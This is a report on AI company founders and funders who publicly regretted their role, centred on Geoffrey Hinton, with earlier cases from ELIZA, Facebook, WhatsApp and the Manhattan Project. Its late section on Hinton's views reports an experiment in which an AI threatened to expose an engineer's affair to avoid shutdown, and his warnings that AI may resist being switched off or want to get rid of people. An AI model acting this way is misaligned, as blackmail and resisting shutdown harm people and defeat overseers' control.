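# Founders and Funders of AI Companies Who Came to Regret Their Role

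## What counts as regret over helping to build an AI company

In this report, a builder is anyone who founded or funded a company that develops artificial intelligence (AI), or did early technical work for one. Since 2023 several builders have said publicly that they regret their part or that the plan behind it failed. An admission is a public statement of this sort, in which a person reassesses their own part in building a company or a technology. Employees who joined later and resigned in protest do not count as builders, though newspapers often report on both groups in the same terms.

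Most of the cases involve frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others started OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in 2015. Former OpenAI employees started Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021. DeepMind was founded in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. Founders of all three talked early on about the danger of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental work. Some also talked about extinction risk, the chance that AI leads to the death of all humans. Many had a theory of why their own company would make the technology safer, so they can be disappointed in that theory as well as in the technology.

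Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, has discussed whether he regrets his work every year since 2023. He studies neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting the connections between many simple units. In 2012, Hinton and two graduate students built a neural network that could identify basic objects in pictures (Fortune, 2024). One of the students was Ilya Sutskever, later OpenAI's chief scientist. Hinton is a founder as well as a scientist because the three formed a company, DNNresearch, which they sold to Google for $44 million. He then worked at Google for ten years.

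### Guilt, and regret without guilt

On 8 October 2024, the day he learned that he would share the Nobel Prize in Physics, Hinton distinguished two kinds of regret (Johnston, 2024, *John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton share the 2024 Nobel Prize for Physics*). The first is guilt over doing something you knew at the time you should not do. The second is regret over something you would do again in the same circumstances but that "may in the end not turn out well". Hinton said he had only the second kind. He was worried that systems more intelligent than people might eventually take control.

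He still drew the same distinction in December 2025, in remarks that Sun (2025) reported. He said that while he was helping to develop AI, he expected it to be mainly good, improving productivity, health care and education. "I wasn't very aware of the risks, and so I don't feel guilty," he said, adding that with the same knowledge he would do the same thing again.

That defence holds only if not knowing was itself no fault. A person who could easily have found out about a danger and did not look has a weaker excuse. Some of the evidence against Hinton comes from Hinton himself. Asked what he could have done differently, he said in the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* (2024) that he wished he had worried about the existential threat sooner. He had always assumed that superintelligence was a long way off. He also recalled that Alan Turing, the British mathematician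 who helped to found computer science, had implied in the early 1950s that people would be finished once machines became smarter than them. That warning was about seventy years old and came from one of the most famous figures in the field.

In his Nobel interview, Hinton stood by his research but regretted not thinking about where it was going. That does not fit neatly into either of the two kinds of regret he distinguishes. The omission is somewhat understandable, since most AI researchers once believed that neural networks would never work, and few people worry about the dangers of a method that barely functions.

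### Agent-regret

Agent-regret is philosophers' term for distress over harm that a person caused without being at fault. The English moral philosopher Bernard Williams used it in *Moral Luck* (1976), a paper published with a reply by the American philosopher Thomas Nagel.

Williams imagined a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over and kills a child. Anybody who hears of the accident can regret the child's death, but only the driver can regret having killed the child. As Wojtowicz explains in *Agent-regret, accidents, and respect*, this agent-regret differs from ordinary regret because it concerns the driver's own act, and from guilt because the driver did nothing wrong. People may also feel it after minor accidents, such as spilling a drink in a pub or smashing a vase. Wojtowicz also allows that guilt and agent-regret can occur together when a person's negligence has a result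 they did not expect.

Williams observed that we would think less of a driver who showed no regret and said only that he had done everything he could. He took this to support the broader claim that outcomes can help determine whether a decision was rational. Andrew Latus disputes the inference in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck*. A real driver can almost never be sure he did everything possible, and he may reasonably wonder whether he could have driven a little more slowly or had his brakes checked more recently. If agent-regret comes from doubts of this kind, it is compatible with the usual view that a decision's justification depends on what the person had reason to believe when making it. Hinton's remarks fit Latus's account closely. He judges his research by what he knew at the time, but still wonders whether he should have thought about safety sooner.

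The lorry driver is still an imperfect model for someone who helped build an AI company. The child is already dead, whereas the harm Hinton fears most has not happened, so his regret rests partly on a prediction and may prove unnecessary. The driver also had no particular reason to expect a death on that road, but people who started frontier labs while warning about extinction risk had reason to think their work could be dangerous.

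For founders who gamble knowingly, a better comparison is the story that Williams based loosely on the life of the painter Paul Gauguin. Williams's Gauguin leaves his family in serious hardship and goes to live on a South Sea island, with no way of knowing whether he will become a great painter. Williams held that only success could justify the choice, and success depends partly on luck. Latus replies that we should ask what evidence Gauguin had of his own talent when he left. If Williams is right, nobody can yet say whether starting OpenAI or Anthropic was a rational decision. Latus's view would let people argue about it now, based on what the founders had reason to believe in 2015 or 2021.

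### Five statements that headlines merge

Most readers will take a headline about regret to mean that the person regrets the work itself and wishes they had not done it. Hinton's case shows how hard it is to find a clear example. When he left Google in 2023, Fortune (2023) reported that he "regrets the work he has devoted his life to". MobileSyrup, drawing on the same New York Times interview, also included the milder wording that part of him regretted his contribution. Both outlets gave the regret in reported speech. They quoted Hinton directly, or nearly so, only as saying that he consoled himself with the "normal excuse" that somebody else would have done the work otherwise. Someone who needs consoling is plainly uneasy, but may not wish they had never done the work.

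Coverage of the Nobel Prize was even less consistent. *Geoffrey Hinton, soft-spoken godfather of AI* (2024), a profile by the news agency AFP in The Jordan Times, described Hinton as "still talking of regret rather than success", citing his remark that in the same circumstances he would do the same again. He repeated the remark two months later in Stockholm, and the Canadian Press reported in CKPGToday's *Nobel recipient Geoffrey Hinton wishes he thoughts of AI safety sooner* (2024) that he did not regret the work. The Canadian Press version is closer to what he said if "regret" means wishing he had acted otherwise.

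Hinton went further in November 2026. Robert Booth (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton*, reported Hinton's view that humans might turn out to have been better off never developing the technology. TechRadar's headline reproduces his wording: *‘It might be that we would have been better off never developing it’*. The "might" and the "we" show that he was making an uncertain judgment about the outcome for humanity. He could hold that view and still believe that his own decisions were reasonable when he made them, so the remark does not contradict what he said in 2024 and 2025.

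A founder or funder may instead regret a strategy. Jaan Tallinn, who helped create Skype, invested in DeepMind and Anthropic hoping to make AI safer, and later expressed doubts about that approach. A funder in this position believes that the money did not buy the influence or caution it was supposed to buy, but need not think that AI is bad or that trying was foolish.

Losing control of a company is yet another kind of grievance. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI as a non-profit and gave it much of its early money, complained in 2023 that it had become a closed, profit-seeking business. Someone with this complaint may want just as much AI as before, but from a company with different owners or rules. Musk founded a rival, xAI, in the same year.

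Sutskever's best-known regret was over acting against OpenAI, the company he had helped to build. In November 2023 he took part in the board's removal of Altman as chief executive, and he soon regretted it, as Hetzner (2024) recalled in a report on Hinton's criticism of Altman at a Nobel press briefing. Someone searching the news for AI founders who expressed regret would find Sutskever and might mistakenly group him with people who wished they had never built the technology.

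Finally, many builders worry about AI without regretting anything. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*, Altman argued in October 2026 that the benefits of AI justify accepting some harm. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned that malign actors could use AI to make bioweapons and that superintelligent AI might wipe out humanity. Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, called these warnings "astonishing admissions". They are awkward for a company chief to make, but they concern the future rather than his own past, and Amodei gave them while running the company. Even Hinton does not mention regret in the University of Toronto's *In his words* (2024), a selection from a second press conference on the day of the Nobel announcement, where he hopes for a better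 life for everybody and doubts whether people can control machines more intelligent than themselves.

Some headlines fall outside all five groups. Windows Central's *OpenAI's Sam Altman just admitted he was "wrong" about AI* reads like a confession, but the rest of the headline makes clear that he regretted talking about AI in a way that made it seem "scary".

Resignations can be mistaken for regret. Harry Booth (2026), in *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, interviewed Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies and quit because he believed the AI race was putting humanity at risk. Coxon was an employee, though the title might suggest a founder. The second half of the title describes his fear that AI could kill us, which doesn't tell readers how he judges his own work. On the same day, Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman (2026), in *‘Gambling with our lives’*,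 reported on a researcher's departure from Anthropic and noted that a senior colleague had publicly agreed with the researcher's warning. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, reported that David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, had left and had argued in The Atlantic that AI labs should operate like nuclear plants. A person can criticize how the industry works in this way without regretting having worked in it.

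### The main cases

The table covers companies that develop AI. Yoshua Bengio, in the second row, is a Canadian computer scientist and a longtime colleague of Hinton's. Most recently, Hinton joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI, which Constantin (2026) covered in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*.

| Person | Role | Company | Date of statement | What the person regretted | What the person did next |
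|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | Founder; later a Google researcher | DNNresearch, Google | 2023 to 2026 | Possible consequences of the research, without guilt; not thinking about safety sooner | Left Google in 2023; joined the call for a containment body in October 2026 |
| Yoshua Bengio | Founder | Element AI | 2023 | Not having put safety ahead of usefulness | Founded LawZero, a non-profit for AI safety research, in 2025 |
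| Jaan Tallinn | Funder | DeepMind, Anthropic | From 2023 | A strategy: investing in labs that cared about safety | Backed public calls to pause the largest AI training runs |
| Elon Musk | Founder and funder | OpenAI | 2023 | Loss of control over the company's direction | Founded xAI in 2023; sued OpenAI in 2024 |
| Ilya Sutskever | Founder | OpenAI | November 2023 | Opposing the company's chief executive | Left in 2024 and co-founded another lab, Safe Superintelligence |
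| Jacob Coxon | Employee | OpenAI, Anthropic | September 2026 | Main theme was fear of the AI race | Explained his resignation to TIME |
| David Robinson | Employee | OpenAI | October 2026 | Main theme was how labs should operate | Argued in The Atlantic for nuclear-style safeguards |

### Limits of the sample

The table doesn't show how common regret is among builders, because people who founded or funded an AI company and feel fine about it seldom make news by saying so. Five of the seven people in the table are builders. Those five would be one in ten if the industry had 50 builders in all and one in a thousand if it had 5,000, and the cases don't show which figure is closer to the truth.

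Silence does not show that someone is content. Some people have signed contracts that restrict what they may say about a former employer, and others still hold shares or hope to work in the field again. Journalists around the world report a Nobel laureate's passing remark, while an early engineer with the same doubts may tell only friends. The sample therefore leans towards people journalists already wanted to interview.

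The same gap makes it risky to infer causes from the table. Several of the people in it had left their companies before they spoke, but we can't conclude that leaving frees people to admit regret without knowing how many builders left and had no regrets, and how many stayed and had some. The table includes neither group. The number of admissions also depends on who counts them. AFP and the Canadian Press both heard Hinton say that he would do the same again, but one reported regret and the other reported none.

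## Earlier admissions, from the first chatbot to social media

People publicly reassessed their own work on computers long before the first frontier lab opened. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote the first chatbot, ELIZA, in the mid-1960s, and by 1976 he had become a leading critic of AI. In 2017 and 2018, several people who had worked on Facebook, YouTube or WhatsApp made admissions about what those services had become.

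### Joseph Weizenbaum and ELIZA

ELIZA generated replies without understanding what people typed. It looked for keywords such as "you" or "I" and used a rule attached to the keyword to turn the user's sentence into a reply. For example, it could turn "I am" followed by any words into "How long have you been" followed by the same words. If no rule applied, it printed a stock phrase such as "please go on". According to Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World’s First Chatbot Dedicated His Life*, Weizenbaum had ELIZA imitate a psychotherapist who lets the client lead because he thought that would be the easiest conversation for a machine to copy.

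Weizenbaum reported in 1966 that some users were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. His best-known story, however, is about his secretary, who had watched him work on it for months and knew it was a program. One day she typed a few sentences to it and then asked him to leave the room. In his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he concluded that brief contact with a simple program could "induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

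The story depends on Weizenbaum's own account. In the Eliza Archaeology project's *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024), David M. Berry says he searched MIT's archives for the secretary's name but did not find it. He also found several versions of the published conversation between ELIZA and a "young lady", and signs that someone had edited it for print. Later writers often confuse the young lady with the secretary. But Weizenbaum's 1967 and 1976 accounts of the secretary agree on what she asked him to do.

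Historians disagree about how surprised Weizenbaum should have been by people's reactions to ELIZA. According to Smithsonian magazine, he wanted to demonstrate a technical ability and had no interest in how people reacted to it. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) argues that he meant the program as a tool for studying how people interpret machines, and that its fame as a chatbot defeated this purpose. In his early writing, Weizenbaum proposed experiments in which subjects would believe that a person was typing ELIZA's replies, which supports the second view. He could still have been shocked by the extent of people's credulity, even if he had planned to study it.

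The idea of using chatbots as therapists turned Weizenbaum against his colleagues. Kenneth Colby, a Stanford psychiatrist who had been his friend and collaborator, promoted it. In 1975 the astronomer Carl Sagan imagined rows of booths where people could talk to a computer therapist for a few dollars a session. Weizenbaum later called computerized psychiatry "an obscene idea".

Weizenbaum argued in his book that there are "certain tasks which computers ought not be made to do", even if they can do them. As Berry explains in *The Limits of Computation*, Weizenbaum believed that human thought cannot be reduced to logical functions. He distinguished deciding, which a program can do by calculation, from choosing, which takes judgment. On this view, computer therapy would be unacceptable however good its results. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, called the book "moralistic and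 incoherent" and replied that computer therapists would be moral if they cured people.

Weizenbaum detested one use of ELIZA, but he came closer to regret when he discussed an earlier job, helping to design a check-processing system for Bank of America. When ben-Aaron (1985) asked him in *Weizenbaum examines computers and society* whether he had been concerned about the social effects at the time, he said, "Not in the slightest." The technical problems were "too much fun", and it had never occurred to him that the project might have side effects he would come to regret. By 1985 he believed that computers had let banks avoid decentralizing and had kept power where it already was.

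Weizenbaum told ben-Aaron that his concerns emerged over about ten years at MIT, during the civil rights movement and the Vietnam War. He was born in Germany to a Jewish family that fled the Nazis, and he often thought about how German academics had behaved under Hitler. His change of mind was slower and more political than it appears in the story of the secretary.

Weizenbaum was less willing than Hinton has been to accept ignorance as an excuse. He said that scientists who claim they can't know how others will use their inventions might be right in an ideal society, but that in the society he lived in it was "perfectly obvious" that the military would adopt something like the computer.

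Weizenbaum founded no company and had no shares to give up, so he does not count as a builder. Like many later critics, though, he had written the software himself, which is partly why audiences cared about his objections. He kept his job at MIT until he retired in 1988.

### Machine learning and the attention business

Social media firms belong in this history because AI chooses most of what their users see. Facebook and YouTube hold far more posts and videos than anyone could look at, so software has to rank them. It uses machine learning, which means it finds patterns in records of what users did before instead of following a programmer's rules. For each post or video, the software estimates how likely a particular person is to click, comment or keep watching, then combines the estimates into a score and shows the highest-scoring items first. It also learns from how the person responds.

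A system like this promotes whatever holds attention. Whether a post is true or good for the reader matters only if that affects how people respond or if engineers build in a separate measure of it.

### Sean Parker

Sean Parker was Facebook's founding president until 2005. In November 2017 he described the company's early thinking in Axios' *Sean Parker unloads on Facebook*. He said the aim was to "consume as much of your time and conscious attention as possible". Likes and comments gave people "a little dopamine hit" and encouraged them to post more, which exploited "a vulnerability in human psychology". He said the inventors, including himself and Mark Zuckerberg, "understood this consciously" and did it anyway.

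Parker's admission goes further than anything Hinton has said about himself, because Parker claimed to have known. What he knew is less clear, since in the same remarks he doubted whether he had understood the consequences of a network with one or two billion members. Perhaps the founders knew they were manipulating people but did not foresee the effect on a whole society. Parker may also remember knowing more than he did, since Facebook did not introduce its Like button until 2009, four years after he left the presidency.

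Parker was already a billionaire and chaired a cancer research institute he had founded. He did not start a campaign against Facebook. He called himself "something of a conscientious objector" to social media. Lee reported in *Facebook founding president sounds alarm* that Parker had stopped using it because it took up too much time, but still had a Facebook account.

### Chamath Palihapitiya

Chamath Palihapitiya was an executive at Facebook, not a founder. As vice president of growth from 2007 to 2011, he helped the company add 650 million users, according to Snyder (2017). In a talk at Stanford's business school in early November 2017, which Snyder reported on, Palihapitiya said that "dopamine-driven feedback loops" were destroying how society works. He said he felt "tremendous guilt", and that in the "deep, deep recesses of our mind" he and his colleagues had known something bad could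 happen.

The talk drew little attention until December, when the technology site The Verge published his remarks. Facebook replied that he had not worked there for more than six years and that it had been a very different company then. Two days later, he wrote on his Facebook page that he believed the company was "a force for good in the world", according to Business Insider's *Former Facebook exec*. He added that he had not meant to criticize one company, "particularly one I love". Two people told reporters for an article published in Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, that Facebook executives had also privately told him they were disappointed.

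His praise for Facebook was less of a reversal than it seemed. The Quint, an Indian news site, noted that he had told the Stanford audience that Facebook "does overwhelming good in the world" and that his criticism was of social media as a whole. His account of what he had known changed more. In November he said that he and his colleagues had half expected harm, but in December he wrote that people had abused social media in ways that "we, their architects, never imagined". This moved him from admitting guilt toward the blameless regret that Hinton describes.

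The timing suggests that Facebook's displeasure had some effect. But the story had also reached the front page of the Daily Mail, and people may well want to qualify a remark they made to a room of students once millions have read it.

The day after his retreat, Facebook published a long post acknowledging that passively scrolling through its feed was not associated with higher well-being. Roger McNamee, an early investor in Facebook who had become one of its critics, said the company had not changed more broadly.

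Palihapitiya had used his fortune from Facebook to start his career as an investor. That fall he raised $600 million for a company that would buy another business and take it public. He responded to social media by quitting it. He advised the students to "get the money" without losing their moral compass, and said his own goal was to gather enough capital to direct it according to his worldview.

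### Justin Rosenstein and Guillaume Chaslot

Justin Rosenstein did early technical work for Facebook. *Man who invented 'Like' button deletes Facebook app over addiction fears* (Embury-Dennis, 2017) credited him with creating the Like button in 2007. *The Creators of Some of Technology’s Most Addictive Features* (Morris, 2017) more cautiously called him a co-creator. In October 2017, Rosenstein told Paul Lewis of The Guardian that likes were "bright dings of pseudo-pleasure". He had blocked himself from Reddit and Snapchat, and asked his assistant to set up his new phone so that he could not download apps.

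Rosenstein's account of his own part was gentler than the one Parker gave a month later. He said that people commonly develop things "with the best of intentions" that then have unintended, negative consequences. Neither Embury-Dennis nor Morris reported what he had earned from Facebook. By 2017 he was helping to lead Asana, a workplace software company he had co-founded. He called for regulation of "psychologically manipulative advertising", and in Vice's *The secret ways social media is built for addiction* he described push notifications as the most insidious kind of manipulation.

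Guillaume Chaslot's case is closest to present-day AI, because he worked on the ranking software itself. A French engineer with a doctorate in AI, he joined Google in 2010 and worked part of the time on YouTube's recommendations. YouTube was already five years old, so he was an employee rather than one of its creators. Google fired him in 2013, citing his performance. Chaslot believed he was fired for pressing for changes to the recommendations. In February 2018 he told Lewis that the system was designed to keep people watching, not to promote truth or balance.

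Chaslot was a salaried engineer with no founder's stake. He wrote a program that followed YouTube's recommendations from one video to the next and recorded which videos came up most often, and he founded the AlgoTransparency project to publish the results. Google disputed his method. Even so, outsiders could check his work, whereas Parker and Palihapitiya offered only their recollections of what people had been thinking.

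### Brian Acton

Brian Acton co-founded the messaging service WhatsApp with Jan Koum. They sold it to Facebook in 2014 for $19 billion, which rose to about $22 billion by the time the deal closed. WhatsApp delivered private messages without ranking them, so Acton's complaint was about privacy and advertising. The founders had charged users $1 a year and hoped to avoid ads. After the sale, Acton proposed charging small amounts for messages beyond a free allowance. Sheryl Sandberg, Facebook's chief operating officer, replied, "It won't scale", according to Privacy International's *WhatsApp founder deletes Facebook and tries to atone*.

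Acton left in 2017, before he had received the last $850 million of his stock grants. He was still worth perhaps $3.6 billion, according to Forbes India's *Seller's Remorse* (2018). Early in 2018 he put $50 million into Signal, a private messaging service, and in March he urged people to delete Facebook. That September he admitted to Forbes, "I sold my users’ privacy to a larger benefit," and said, "I am a sellout," according to VentureBeat's *WhatsApp cofounder Brian Acton calls himself a sellout for taking Facebook's cash* (2018).

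VentureBeat wondered how the founders had expected Facebook, which lived on advertising, to earn back what it paid. That is a fair objection to any suggestion that ads surprised them. Acton later gave a different defense in another talk at Stanford, which Sherman (2019) reported in *WhatsApp Co-Founder Brian Acton Repeats Call to Delete Facebook*. He had owned only a minority stake, and he had to think about his investors and 50 employees who would profit from the sale. "I didn’t have the full clout to say no if I wanted to," he said. Those limits make him less responsible for the sale, although he did not say he had wanted to refuse.

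### From success to campaign

Each story follows at least part of the same sequence, in which a person succeeds, leaves the company, makes an admission and then campaigns for change. The writer Maria Farrell later criticized the warm welcome that repentant technologists receive.

| Person | Success | Exit | Admission | Campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joseph Weizenbaum | ELIZA, 1966 | None before retiring in 1988 | 1976 and 1985 | Wrote and lectured against misuse of computers |
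| Sean Parker | Facebook's founding president | 2005 | November 2017 | None |
| Chamath Palihapitiya | Facebook's growth, 2007 to 2011 | 2011 | November 2017; softened in December | None |
| Justin Rosenstein | Like button | 2008 | October 2017 | Called for regulation |
| Guillaume Chaslot | None comparable | Fired in 2013 | February 2018 | AlgoTransparency |
| Brian Acton | Sale of WhatsApp, 2014 | 2017 | September 2018 | Signal, from early 2018 |

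Only Rosenstein followed the whole sequence in order, and his campaign was the mildest. Acton was already funding Signal months before he called himself a sellout. Parker and Palihapitiya, who had the most prominent jobs at Facebook, made admissions but did not go on to campaign.

The dates also cast doubt on the idea that leaving a company makes people speak out. The five social media figures left over a period of twelve years, but all of their admissions fall within twelve months. The most likely explanation for the timing is public anger at the platforms after the 2016 US presidential election. University of Toronto Mississauga's *Facebook confessions* describes a study by the media scholars Tero Karppi and David Nieborg, who date the wave of insider criticism to that election. The article also shows how easily people can assume that insiders speak out as they leave, since it presents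 Palihapitiya's Stanford remarks as a farewell message when he had left Facebook six years earlier.

Journalists may also have contributed to the bunching. Lewis interviewed both Rosenstein and Chaslot, and other former employees might have said similar things in 2014 if a reporter had asked.

### Joseph Rotblat and the atomic bomb

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, left the Manhattan Project before it built the first atomic bombs. He had joined in 1944 because he believed that the Allies needed a bomb to deter Hitler from using one. He soon suspected that Germany would not manage to build one, but he kept working, "very unhappy" about it, because he could not rule out that the Germans would find a shortcut, as he recalled in a passage quoted in *Joseph Rotblat*. He resigned late that year after learning that they had abandoned their effort.

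Rotblat gave up no fortune by leaving the project, but US authorities nearly blocked his departure and told him not to discuss his reasons, according to Digital Commonwealth, an online archive. In 1957 he helped found the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists discuss nuclear disarmament, and in 1995 he shared the Nobel Peace Prize with the organization. He published his full public account of leaving the bomb project in a 1985 essay, decades after he began campaigning.

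Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project because he feared a German bomb, and he left when he learned that Germany was not building one. Acton's opposition to advertising gave him a similar test, but he had already sold WhatsApp by the time Facebook failed it. Most people who have such a test do not act on it. Many other scientists joined the Manhattan Project for the same reason as Rotblat, but Holdren noted in *Retrospective* that only Rotblat left on moral grounds once that fear had gone.

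## Changed beliefs about the technology: Hinton and Bengio

For most of their careers, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio believed that machines as intelligent as people were a distant prospect. In the first half of 2023, both concluded that such machines might be only five to twenty years away. They had nothing as definite to go on as Rotblat, who left the Manhattan Project after learning that Germany had abandoned its bomb project. Each had co-founded a company that a larger one bought, but they were troubled by their research, which had begun decades before either company existed.

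### Hinton as a founder

According to *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google* (Prakash, 2023), Hinton began working on neural networks in 1972 as a graduate student at the University of Edinburgh. In the 1980s he helped develop backpropagation, a method of working out how much each connection in a network contributed to a wrong answer, so that a program can adjust them all.

Hinton was a founder only briefly. After his success with image recognition in 2012, the Chinese technology company Baidu offered him $12 million for the rights to his work. According to the journalist Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Hinton instead took a Toronto lawyer's advice to set up a three-person company and auction it. From a hotel room near Lake Tahoe, he took bids by email from Baidu, Google, Microsoft and DeepMind, then two years old. Google paid $44 million, almost four times Baidu's first offer. The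 University of Toronto's *U of T neural networks start-up acquired by Google* (2013) announced the acquisition that March and named Sutskever's fellow student Alex Krizhevsky as the third founder.

Google bought DNNresearch when the company was less than two years old. It served mainly as a way to sell its founders' expertise, and Hinton's later regret has little to do with anything the company did.

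Hinton worried publicly about AI before 2023, but about dangers other than machines taking over. In a 2021 speech to graduates in Mumbai, which CNN quoted after he left Google, he called autonomous weapons "much more immediate and much more terrifying" than a robot takeover, which he thought was "a very long way off". He told The New York Times in 2023 that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away, or even longer.

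Part of the reason was that Hinton had long thought computer models were less powerful than the brain, as MIT Sloan reported from a talk he gave two days after the news of his departure. Someone who believes that will expect progress to come only after researchers understand the brain better, which Hinton had spent his career trying to do.

### What language models changed

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next word of a text. In an interview with Zhao (2025), *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, Hinton explained why he thinks that predicting well requires understanding. Older autocomplete programs kept a table of how often phrases occurred, so they followed "fish and" with "chips". A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers that stand for features of its meaning, and it learns how the features of different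 words interact. Hinton believes that people understand sentences in much the same way. People who agree with him will take a chatbot's good answers as a sign of real understanding, which others may doubt.

He also compared how computers and brains pass on what they learn. In the summary of a Cambridge lecture, which the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk published as *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023), he noted that engineers design digital computers so that different machines can run exactly the same computation. A neural network's knowledge consists of its connection strengths, which are numbers, so anyone who stores them can run the network again after its computer is gone. Hinton called this kind of knowledge "immortal" in 2022, in a passage that *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024) quotes. A brain's knowledge is "mortal" because its connection strengths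 are useful only in that brain.

Copies can therefore pool what they learn. Suppose that *n* copies of a network start with the same connection strengths, *w*. Each copy studies different data and works out its own set of changes, *d*₁ to *d*ₙ. The copies then average the changes, and all of them move to:

*w* + (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₙ) / *n*

Every copy of an AI model benefits from data that other copies processed. Hinton told the BBC that it was as if 10,000 people all knew something whenever one of them learned it (Fortune, 2023).

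People can't share knowledge by averaging the connection strengths in their brains. One person has to talk or demonstrate and the other has to imitate, which Hinton (2023) called "a slow and painful process" in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence*. Bengio, who adopted the argument, puts the capacity of spoken language at 39 bits per second. At that rate, reading out the connection strengths of a network with a trillion connections, at 16 bits each, would take about 13,000 years. In his summary for the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, Hinton describes digital systems as millions of times more efficient than people at sharing information, which he considers one reason chatbots know thousands of times more than any one person.

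By 2023, engineers at Google and elsewhere had been training networks on many machines at once for years, but the resulting models had only recently begun to work so well. Hinton took this as evidence that he had been wrong to consider the brain superior. Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers* reports that the progress of the previous five years had changed his thinking.

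The argument also explains how a machine could come to know more than a person, but it explains less well how a machine could learn faster from the same experience. A child learns to speak from far fewer words than a language model needs. Hinton has since suggested how models might need less data. If a model reasons from some of its beliefs to a conclusion that contradicts another, the contradiction shows that something needs correcting, and the model can train on the contradiction without new text. He concluded that models can get "hugely smarter without a lot more data", according to Fortune (2026).

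None of this shows that a very capable machine would harm anyone. For that, Hinton relies on an argument about subgoals, the intermediate aims a system adopts to reach the goal it was given. A person who wants to get to America first has to get to an airport. An AI agent, a system that can act as well as answer questions, needs to stay in existence to achieve almost anything, so it has a reason to resist being switched off even if nobody gave it that aim. Hinton told Zhao about an experiment in which an AI read emails suggesting that an engineer who might shut it down was having an affair, and threatened to expose him. In September 2026, the month he briefed US senators, Hinton warned that AI "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people" (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*).

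### How far the estimates moved

Hinton and Bengio have both estimated when AI will match or surpass people. They were not always estimating quite the same thing, but their dates are close.

| Speaker and date | What the estimate was for | Years away | Calendar years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, March 2023 | General-purpose AI | 20 or fewer | By 2043 |
| Hinton, May 2023 | AI that outsmarts people | 5 to 20 | 2028 to 2043 |
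| Bengio, August 2023 | Human-level AI | 5 to 20, with 90% confidence | 2028 to 2043 |
| Hinton, April 2025 | Superintelligence | 4 to 19 | 2029 to 2044 |

Hinton's estimate changed most in early 2023, when he gave up a figure of several decades. His 2025 estimate hardly differs in calendar years from the one he gave in May 2023, though PPC Land, a marketing news site, called it "a significant acceleration". He added in 2025 that there was a good chance of superintelligence within ten years, so he may have come to favor the earlier part of the range.

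His past predictions give little reason to trust any of these dates closely. In 2016 he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. He later admitted that he had focused too narrowly on analyzing images and had overestimated the speed of change, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. At about the same time, he was underestimating how quickly AI would progress in language. He told Zhao that ten years earlier, he would have said that a program able to answer any question like a mediocre expert was 30 years away.

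Hinton compares forecasting AI to driving in fog, where a car's tail lights are clear at 100 yards and invisible at 200. He thinks people can see a year or two ahead, but that ten years is "much too far". His own forecast range extends to almost twenty years. The width of that range is more informative than either end because it rules out the belief that the problem belongs to another generation.

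### Leaving Google

The New York Times reported Hinton's departure on 1 May 2023. He told Lazarus (2023), in *The godfather of AI*, that he had been unable to sleep for months, and compared the situation to aliens landing without people realizing because the aliens spoke such good English.

Hinton clarified on Twitter the same day that he had left so that he could discuss the dangers of AI without considering the effect on Google, and added that "Google has acted very responsibly". He told Zhao in December 2025 that Google had built working chatbots early and held them back from the public, partly to avoid interfering with its search business. Despite this commercial motive, he still considered the company's conduct fairly responsible up to the time he left.

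Zhao's interview also shows that Hinton did not give up his job in order to speak. He was 75 and had always planned to retire at that age, and he said, "I was leaving Google anyway." He chose the date so that he could talk freely to the Times on 1 May. His fears therefore explain the exact date and what he said, but he would probably have retired around then without them.

Hinton warned of the danger but was more hesitant about policy. In March 2023 an open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Bengio signed it. According to Smithsonian Magazine, Hinton did not sign, because he thought the United States should not stop if countries such as China would carry on. Yet he told the Times that companies should not scale up the technology further until they knew whether they could control it.

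By November 2026 he had moved away from his earlier position on China. Kennedy reported that he was glad Anthropic was warning of the dangers, but was not convinced by its argument for pressing on in case China got there first. She placed him firmly among those who want to slow AI down.

### Hinton's statements in 2025 and 2026

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, disappointed Hinton. When he asked it whether Geoffrey Hinton had won the Nobel Prize, it twice answered no before searching the web. He still told Zhao that he expected superintelligence sooner than before because so much more money and so many more researchers were going into AI, which is a reasonable inference.

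He had also found a reason for hope. He knew of only one case in which a less intelligent being controlled a more intelligent one, that of a baby and its mother. He proposed building AI that cares about people as a mother cares about her child, and argued that such a system would not rewrite its own code to stop caring, just as most mothers would not want to lose their maternal instincts. He had held this view for only a few months. Evolution produced maternal care over a very long time, and he did not explain how engineers could reproduce it in a few years.

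In October 2026, Hinton told The Guardian that people had only "a couple of years" to adapt to the "alien beings" they were creating. He also replied to Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, who had said that all of Hinton's predictions were wrong and that his estimate of a 10% to 20% chance of extinction had no scientific basis. According to Constantin, Hinton answered that he was pointing to a serious risk, not making a specific prediction. He said nobody would board a bus that had a 10% chance of crashing.

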